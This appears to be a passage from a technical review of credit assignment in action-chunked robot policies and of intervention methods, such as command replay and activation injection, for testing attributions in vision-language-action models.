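The critic's input now contains the same actions that produced the h rewards. A failure after "align, forward, stay open" lowers the value of that sequence but is not evidence about "align, forward, close". The paper proves that the update is unbiased if the estimate of what follows the chunk is unbiased.

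The proof assumes that whoever collected the data chose each chunk in advance, which human demonstrators don't do. Suppose the mug slides left or right at random just after a chunk begins, and the demonstrator follows it. Every recorded chunk succeeds, so the critic learns a value of 1 for both the left and right chunks. But a robot that commits to either chunk in advance would succeed only half the time. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) proves a bound on this bias for data in which such reactions matter little.

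On 25 simulated manipulation tasks from OGBench, Q-chunking reached 86% success after training on recorded data and then on the robot's own attempts. The same method reached 63% with single actions, and 50% when it used single actions and added up rewards over several steps without a chunked critic. Better credit assignment is probably only part of the reason, since the chunked policy also paused less and explored more widely.

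Q-chunking's critic gives the whole chunk a single value, so an output of 1 for the three-action chunk is compatible with any split between positions. We could run the critic on altered chunks, such as the same one with no movement at position 0, and compute Shapley values from its outputs. For the five-action chunks used in most of the experiments, this would take only 32 evaluations and no robot trials. But chunks altered this way are rare in the training data, so the critic's estimates for them may be poor.

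### Advantages for chunks and for single actions

Other methods train the policy with advantages. An advantage is how much better things went than the critic expected. Hahn and Choi (2026), in *Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction*, present ACPPO, a chunked version of PPO, a widely used method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The critic V(s) in ACPPO estimates future reward from the state alone, and the method computes one advantage for each chunk:

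A = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^(h−1)·r_{t+h−1} + γ^h·V(s_{t+h}) − V(s_t) + γ^h·A_next

A_next is the advantage at the start of the next chunk. In the grasp example, with γ = 1 and the policy that succeeds 45% of the time, the chance of success rises to 0.9 after the alignment, stays there during the forward movement and reaches 1 when the fingers close. The changes are 0.45, 0 and 0.1. ACPPO adds them up and assigns 0.55 to the chunk.

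A second version, ACPPO-Corr, adds a network that corrects the planned action at every step based on the current state. On 25 simulated robot tasks with chunks of four actions, ACPPO-Corr scored 30.4% higher than ordinary PPO, while ACPPO without corrections scored lower than PPO. When the trained correction network was given the state from the start of the chunk instead of the current state, its performance fell to 84%, so part of the gain came from reacting within the chunk.

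Hahn and Choi also trained ACPPO-Corr with a separate advantage for each step, and this version did worse. They argue that the training signal should apply to the whole chunk because the planner chooses the whole chunk at once.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RLinf-VLA*, found the opposite for OpenVLA-OFT, a large vision-language-action model. In PPO training, using one value per action gave higher success rates and lower critic error than using one value per chunk on a set of 25 pick-and-place tasks. It also gave higher success rates on LIBERO-Goal.

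Hahn and Choi trained small networks from scratch on exact state information and changed only the advantage. Zang and colleagues started from a pretrained model that takes images as input and changed the critic as well as the advantage. Because the two comparisons differ in several ways, it's hard to say which difference matters. Both approaches remain in use; *StructRL* (2026), for example, assigns one advantage to each chunk.

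Action-level advantages also may not identify the action that mattered. In RLinf-VLA, the critic predicts the values for all positions from the observation at the start of the chunk, so its predictions can't change when the hand lines up. In the grasp example, the critic would predict 0.45 at every position, and the entire prediction error of 0.55 would appear at the third action, when the reward arrives. PPO's usual estimator then passes this error back to earlier actions with a fixed decay. With a decay factor of 0.9 per step, the closing would get 0.55, the useless forward movement 0.50 and the alignment 0.45. These numbers reflect each action's distance from the reward, so the useless movement wrongly gets more credit than the alignment.

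### Credit between chunks

Some training methods don't even distinguish between chunks. In GRPO, the policy attempts the same task several times, and every chunk of attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward)/(standard deviation of rewards)

as *Learn Where Outcomes Diverge* (2026) describes for chunked policies. If six of eight attempts succeed, every chunk in a successful attempt gets +0.58 and every chunk in a failed one gets −1.73. A robot that grasps the mug perfectly and then drops it beside the shelf would be less likely to repeat the good grasp.

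*Price the Action Chunks* (Zou, Lu et al., 2026) adds credit for individual chunks without training a critic. Its method, PRICE, matches moments from different attempts that have similar images and joint readings. It estimates the chance of success at each moment from the success rate of other attempts that passed through a similar one. A chunk's credit is the estimate at its end minus the estimate at its start, and PRICE adds a multiple of this to the GRPO advantage.

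PRICE ignores a difference if it could easily be due to chance. Each estimate has an error margin of

√(ln(4/δ)/(2N))

where N is the number of attempts behind it and δ sets how strict the test is. With δ = 0.1 and 200 attempts at each end, the margins add up to 0.19, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.75 counts. With 50 attempts at each end they add up to 0.38, and the same rise doesn't count. With only the seven other attempts in a group of eight, they exceed 1, and no difference can pass. PRICE therefore also uses attempts from earlier rounds of training. Without them, average success on two LIBERO suites fell from 98.3% to 94.0%, almost the same as GRPO's 93.9%.

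PRICE averaged 99.0% on four LIBERO suites, up from 48.9% before reinforcement learning. On two real-robot tasks it averaged 61.25%, compared with 47.5% for a version that gave the same credit to every chunk in an attempt.

Zou and colleagues also tested the credits directly, which is rare. They restarted the original policy many times from saved simulator states at the start and end of chunks and measured how the success rate changed between the two. The credit had the same sign as this change in 97.5% of the cases that PRICE kept after filtering out chance differences (leaving out ties), and in 77.2% of cases before that filter.

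This is good evidence that success became more or less likely during those chunks, but the chunks may not have caused the change. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the start, and the same chunk leads to a chance of 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which way the mug wobbles. Identical actions then get a credit of +0.4 in one attempt and −0.4 in another. Zou and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are exact, these credits average out to the chunk's true advantage over many attempts. The credit from a single attempt still reflects luck as well as the chunk's effect. PRICE also gives every action in a chunk the same credit.

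### How many actions are worth committing to?

Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, train separate critics for different numbers of actions. The critic Q^k receives only the first k actions of a chunk and estimates the future reward if the robot executes them and then replans. The robot samples several chunks and picks the chunk and length with the best score:

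score = (Q^k − V^k)/γ^k

V^k is a baseline for the value of chunks of length k in that state. Comparing the Q^k values directly would almost always favour the shortest length. If the reward is still far away, Q^k is roughly γ^k times the value of the state k steps later. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.99 for one action and 0.85 for 16, so the shorter chunk scores higher even if both lead to equally good states. The method also rescales the scores within each length so that a length isn't chosen just because its scores vary widely.

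The robot tends to commit to long sequences in free space and short ones near contact. The method reached 96% success on the OGBench tasks, compared with 86% for fixed-length Q-chunking. It also outperformed Q-chunking when Gireesh and colleagues applied it to GR00T N1.6 on 24 simulated tabletop tasks.

The critics could also roughly split credit within a chunk. Q⁴ − Q¹ estimates what the robot gains by committing to positions 1 to 3 instead of replanning after position 0. The GR00T tests used lengths of 1, 4, 8 and 16, so we could compare four groups of positions this way. But Gireesh and colleagues warn that when the robot is far from a reward, differences between these critics mostly reflect estimation errors, so the split would be most useful near the end of a task.

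### Why rewards can't judge discarded actions

A reward depends on what the robot did. The mug robot discarded its premature grasp, a[6|0], so the outcome gives no direct evidence of whether that grasp would have worked. If training credited the whole chunk for the later success, it would encourage the premature grasp along with the actions that ran. If the discarded actions had no effect on the outcome, these false credits cancel out on average over many attempts, but they add noise.

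When an episode ends in the middle of a chunk, ACPPO masks the remaining actions during training so that they don't affect the update. Zang and colleagues found that masking everything after the task was complete improved GRPO training on LIBERO-Goal but made no clear difference on the pick-and-place tasks. To evaluate a discarded action, we need other attempts in which the robot executed a similar one, or a simulator that can return to the moment the robot switched chunks and continue with the old chunk.

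Many training setups avoid the problem by executing every chunk in full, as *ACCRUE* (2026) does. But if the policy later runs with a shorter execution horizon, the value a chunk received in training includes the effects of actions that the robot now discards.

### Different credits, same training

The table shows four ways to assign credit for the successful grasp when the policy lines up the hand in 50% of draws and closes the fingers in 90%.

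| Training signal | Align | Forward | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole outcome for every action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chunk advantage | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Change in the chance of success at each step | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Shapley values with resampled actions | 0.475 | 0 | 0.075 |

The four ways of assigning credit contradict each other as explanations of this grasp. The first two credit the forward movement, which did nothing. Yet all four give the same policy update on average, because only the part of a credit that varies with the action affects the average. In successful episodes where the policy drew a different forward movement, that movement gets just as much credit, so training favours neither on average.

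Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove this equivalence for Shapley values in general. They state it for any replacement actions, but it seems to hold only when the replacements come from the policy itself. In this example, replacing the removed actions with no movement would halve the average update.

The choice of signal still affects how fast a policy learns, because some signals are noisier than others. In a simulated task where only two of 100 actions could matter, policies trained with the Shapley method learned more reliably than those trained with any alternative when the rewards contained random noise. Without noise, several alternatives did as well or better. So if a policy improves when trained on a signal, we can infer that the signal points in a useful direction on average, but not that its credits are right for a particular episode.

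An advantage can be zero even for an action that the outcome depended on. If the policy always lined up the hand and closed the fingers correctly, the critic would predict success every time, and a successful grasp would give the chunk an advantage of 0. There would be nothing left for training to change, but the mug would still be on the table without the closing command.

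## How can an attribution be tested while the robot keeps replanning?

If we block the mug robot's closing command at time 7 and let the robot carry on, the model call at time 8 will probably close the fingers instead, and the robot will still lift the mug. That doesn't mean the blocked command had no effect, because the outcome of the episode depends on both the changed action and how later model calls respond to the changed movement.

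We need two measurements to separate an intervention's own effect from the effect of later replanning. The direct effect is the change the intervention causes when we hold the outputs of later policy calls fixed. The total effect is the change it causes when those outputs can vary in response.

### A 2 cm error and its correction

Suppose we edit the chunk from time 2 so that its two executed actions move the gripper 2 cm too far to the left, and suppose each later call halves the error. The call at time 4 moves the gripper back by 1 cm and the call at time 6 by another 0.5 cm, so the fingers close 0.5 cm off centre. The grasp works if the error is at most 1 cm, so it still succeeds.

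| Chunk from time 2 | Later commands | Error at the grasp | Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 | Succeeds |
| Edited | Newly predicted | 0.5 cm left | Succeeds |
| Edited | Replayed from the original run | 2 cm left | Fails |
| Original | Replayed from the edited run | 1.5 cm right | Fails |

The total effect is 0.5 cm. Replaying the original later commands prevents the robot from correcting itself and gives the direct effect, 2 cm. The later calls therefore corrected 1.5 cm, and the last row isolates this correction.

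The direct effect and the correction add up to the total effect for distance (2 − 1.5 = 0.5), but not for success. The edit's direct effect is to ruin the grasp, yet its total effect on the grasp is zero because the correction makes the grasp succeed in the edited run. The same correction would make the grasp fail in the original run, so its effect depends on the movement we combine it with.

The run in the last row follows a definition from *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which deals with several agents acting in turn. We keep the original action but make selected agents act as they would have after the changed action, while the others act as they did originally. If we treat each later model call as an agent, we can divide the correction between the calls. The call at time 4 accounts for 1 cm and the call at time 6 for 0.5 cm. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential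 Decision Making* (2024) builds on this to separate what an action changes through later agents' decisions from what it changes through the environment. For a robot, the environment includes any object the arm has pushed.

### What a replay holds fixed

The example assumes step-wise deltas, so the 2 cm error persists during the replay. With absolute targets, the first replayed command would pull the arm back to its original path, and the error at the grasp would be zero even though no later call had responded to it. In that case we should measure the direct effect at the end of the edited part, before the replayed targets erase it.

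With chunk-wise deltas, the error stays if we replay the network's outputs, because the software adds them to the newly measured pose. Replaying the targets that the software calculated in the original run removes the error.

Temporal ensembling averages the actions that overlapping chunks predict for the same timestep, so an edited chunk also contributes to later commands. Replaying the recorded commands would remove that influence, so we replay the chunks from later calls and recompute the averages. In real-time chunking, the old chunk guides the generation of the new one, so the next call's output can depend on the edited chunk as well as on the new image.

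A replay also needs a baseline, so we should first replay the original commands unedited and see whether the robot still lifts the mug. A deterministic simulator should reproduce the run exactly. On a real arm, small differences in friction or in the mug's position can add up because no new policy call corrects them. If the unedited replay succeeds in only 15 of 20 attempts, we should compare the edited replay's success rate with that figure.

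Replay becomes less useful once the edit has changed the robot's contact with objects. Suppose the edited movement knocks the mug 3 cm to the left at time 5. The replayed commands close the fingers where the mug used to be and lift an empty hand. By definition this is still part of the direct effect, but the policy would probably have adjusted to the mug's new position. Contact can also make the result very sensitive to the size of the edit. A fingertip that clears the rim after a 1 mm edit may tip the mug over after a 2 mm edit. It is therefore safest to report the direct effect up to the first contact that differs from the original run, and the total effect for the rest of the episode.

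### From one action to every call

We can intervene on anything from a single number to the whole episode.

| Intervention | Example | What an effect can be traced to |
|---|---|---|
| One position | Replace a[3\|2] | One command |
| One whole chunk | Use a chunk from a different noise draw | One call |
| One component in one call | Patch one layer during the call at time 2 | Part of the network at one moment |
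| The same component in every call | Patch that layer throughout the episode | Part of the network, but no particular moment |

The edits to actions and chunks require no access to the network's internals. We can also search for a useful edit instead of choosing one ourselves. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) looks for a sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions and would have led to a better outcome. With k = 1, such a search could find a single action that, if changed, would have made a failed grasp succeed.

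Wulff and Cangelosi patch a component in one call. Covering all 18 layers and 50 positions of π0.5's action expert this way would take 900 reruns, or about 76 seconds at the 84 milliseconds per call mentioned earlier. Each rerun shows how the patch changes the prediction. To find out how it changes the movement, we have to finish denoising, execute the patched chunk, and then continue once with replayed commands and once with live calls.

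Patching every call usually has a larger effect than patching one, but we can't divide that effect by the number of calls to get the effect of one patch. Suppose an edit adds 2 cm to the left in every chunk and each call still halves the existing error. The error from a single edit would fade, but with every chunk edited it grows from 2 to 3 to 3.5 cm over three chunks and approaches 4 cm if the episode continues.

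Testing an attribution is harder still when the strength of the edit depends on the robot's behaviour. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers selected neurons throughout an episode and adjusts the steering strength with a feedback controller, because constant edits degraded the robot's execution. The edit at time 6 therefore depends on what the edit at time 4 did. To measure the neurons' effect, we would have to record the strengths and apply them again as a fixed schedule.

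### Matching the state, the noise and the size of the edit

Two runs with different instructions soon put the arm in different places, so the policy also receives different images. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids this by recording the policy's inputs at every replanning step of one successful run. It then reruns the policy on each recorded input with a changed instruction and the same starting noise, so any difference between the original and new chunks comes from the instruction. The method doesn't show how these differences would build up on a moving robot. Testing that requires a separate run for each instruction, with both runs starting from the same saved simulator state and having the same random events in the environment.

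Noise matters even more when we copy activations between runs of a flow policy. Grant and colleagues show why. If we overwrite the activations that determine the velocity, the network can no longer adapt to its own starting noise. The copied velocities add up to the source action minus the source noise, so the result is

final action = source action + (new noise − source noise)

Suppose the source noise was −1 and the source action was 1, so the velocities add up to 2. If a new run starts from 0.5 and uses the same velocities, it ends at 2.5 instead of 1. In a simulated test, Grant and colleagues reproduced the source action exactly when they matched the noise. Two fresh noise draws gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with an action size of 1.03.

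We also need to test a random edit of equal size, because a large change to a network's activations can spoil a movement whatever its content. In text-based agents, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, and that a random direction of the same size produced it equally often. The study also distinguished changing the action at all from changing it to the intended one. Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, but this edit had no intended target and mainly measured disruption.

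### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues ran the largest set of interventions of this kind. They recorded a policy's activations during one task (the source), then gave it a different task (the destination) and replaced its activations with the recorded ones throughout the episode. In π0.5, they did this at all 50 action positions in the last two layers of the action expert.

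An episode counts as overridden if its actions have a higher cosine similarity to those of the source run than to those of a normal destination run. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The main results exclude ties, where the two similarities differ by no more than 0.05.

| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|
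| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% (action direction), 52.8% (gripper velocity) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (gripper velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

X-VLA's near-perfect rate depends on ties, but the π0.5 result hardly does. GR00T's two figures use different measures, and ties can't explain the gap because they made up only 5.6% of its episodes. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines injections into the action expert, which gave 78.6%, with injections into the vision-language backbone, which gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the expert produces the movement and the backbone selects the goal. But the expert is also closer to the output, so less of the network remains to counteract the edit.

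The robot can follow the source's direction without completing the source task. It usually reached for places where the source task's objects would have been, and π0.5 completed the destination task in only 2.6% of episodes. Grant and colleagues compared whole paths using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two movements. By this measure, π0.5's path was closer to the source run than to the destination run in 87.0% of 338 episodes. On the long tasks of LIBERO-10, which had only 24 episodes, the figure was 45.8%, compared with 95.8% by action direction. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower figure to injected runs that ended early, which can look closer to the destination run because it is shorter.

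### The same test on a real arm

The strongest evidence comes from a real UR10e arm with a fine-tuned π0.5. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. This time, Grant and colleagues reused the source run's noise in every call. The table shows how often the arm did the source task.

| Condition | Source: blocks, instruction: toy | Source: toy, instruction: blocks |
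|---|---|---|
| Source activations | 26/26 | 18/26 |
| No injection | 0/24 | 0/25 |
| Random direction of equal size | 0/25 | 1/23 |

In the eight attempts that didn't count as the toy task, the arm still began by reaching for the toy and turned away only after failing to grasp it. The controls show that a disturbance of this size isn't enough by itself to make the arm switch tasks. The injected activations can steer a whole movement, including the grasp and the placement.

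In a further test, Grant and colleagues moved the source object 10 to 15 cm before injecting the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air. Without injection, the same policy reached the object in its new place. They conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates.

But the noise test suggests a simpler explanation. With matched noise, overwriting the last two layers reproduces the source action exactly, whatever the camera shows. Injecting these activations in every call is therefore equivalent to playing back the recorded chunks, which would also miss a moved object. The 50 misses show that the current image can't correct an injected movement, but they don't show how the policy represents positions when it runs normally. Experiments that move objects without editing the network are better evidence of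 that.

This also affects how we interpret the experiment in terms of direct and total effects. Every call receives recorded activations, so no later call can respond to an earlier one. The arm follows the source recording throughout, and the test therefore can't measure how much a normally functioning policy would have corrected.

### How much of the recording is needed?

Grant and colleagues also mixed the live and recorded activations in different proportions. They ran 35 simulated episodes for each proportion, using seven pairs of tasks.

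| Share of recorded activations | Classified as source | Destination task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0/35 | 34/35 |
| 25% | 4/35 | 19/35 |
| 50% | 34/35 | 3/35 |
| 75% | 35/35 | 5/35 |
| 100% | 35/35 | 4/35 |

At 25%, the injection often spoiled the instructed task without redirecting the robot to the other one, so a drop in success would be poor evidence that the source had taken over. Average similarity to the source was highest (0.71) at 50% and fell to 0.55 with complete replacement. Unmatched noise may explain this decline, because a partly live network can still remove some of its own noise.

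The alignment of the recordings has a modest effect on the override rate. The standard method matches them by step number, so the source and destination may be in different phases of their tasks. In a test with 54 episodes per condition, matching by step number gave an override rate of 100%, matching by the shape of the movement gave 94.4%, and shuffling the recordings gave 87.0%. On three other versions of π0.5, shuffling gave 70–72%, about the same as matching by movement.

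If the source task mostly moves the arm left and the destination task mostly moves it right, leftward actions will resemble the source in almost any order. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that the robot repeated the source's steps in sequence, and we can't use it to identify which recorded call was responsible. The real arm's 26 completed stacks are better evidence of a correctly ordered movement.

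### Which call and which position?

A separate experiment with GR00T N1.5 comes closer to locating the important calls. Grant and colleagues switched off learned features during only part of an episode. Average success fell from 100% to 70.3% when they did this early in the episode, but only to 86.2% in the middle and 86.4% late. Switching the features off throughout gave 69.5%, hardly worse than switching them off only early. The early calls therefore seem to matter most, even though later calls had time to correct the damage. Each period can include many calls, and the result doesn't distinguish between positions in a chunk.

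We also can't use the replanning schedule to work out which call was responsible. For one set of simulated π0.5 runs, Grant and colleagues describe the schedule as "standard chunked action execution", which doesn't specify how many of the 50 actions the robot executed before the next call.

A more specific test would inject the recorded activations into a single call, with matched noise, and then continue the episode once with replayed commands and once with live calls. Testing each call in a ten-call episode with a real and a random edit, both continuations and 20 noise draws would take 800 runs. This is feasible in simulation, since Grant and colleagues released more than 420,000 episodes.

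We could also inject the activation at only one position, but the effect could spread to others. Suppose we replace the activation at position 3 after the last layer of π0.5's action expert. The partly denoised action at that position goes back into the network at the next denoising step, where the other action tokens attend to it, so their actions can change too. Only a replacement in the final denoising step changes position 3 alone, and that amounts to changing the action directly, so it tests the action rather than the network. To find out which part of the network mattered, we have to inject the activations in an earlier layer, so that the remaining layers can still combine them with the current image.
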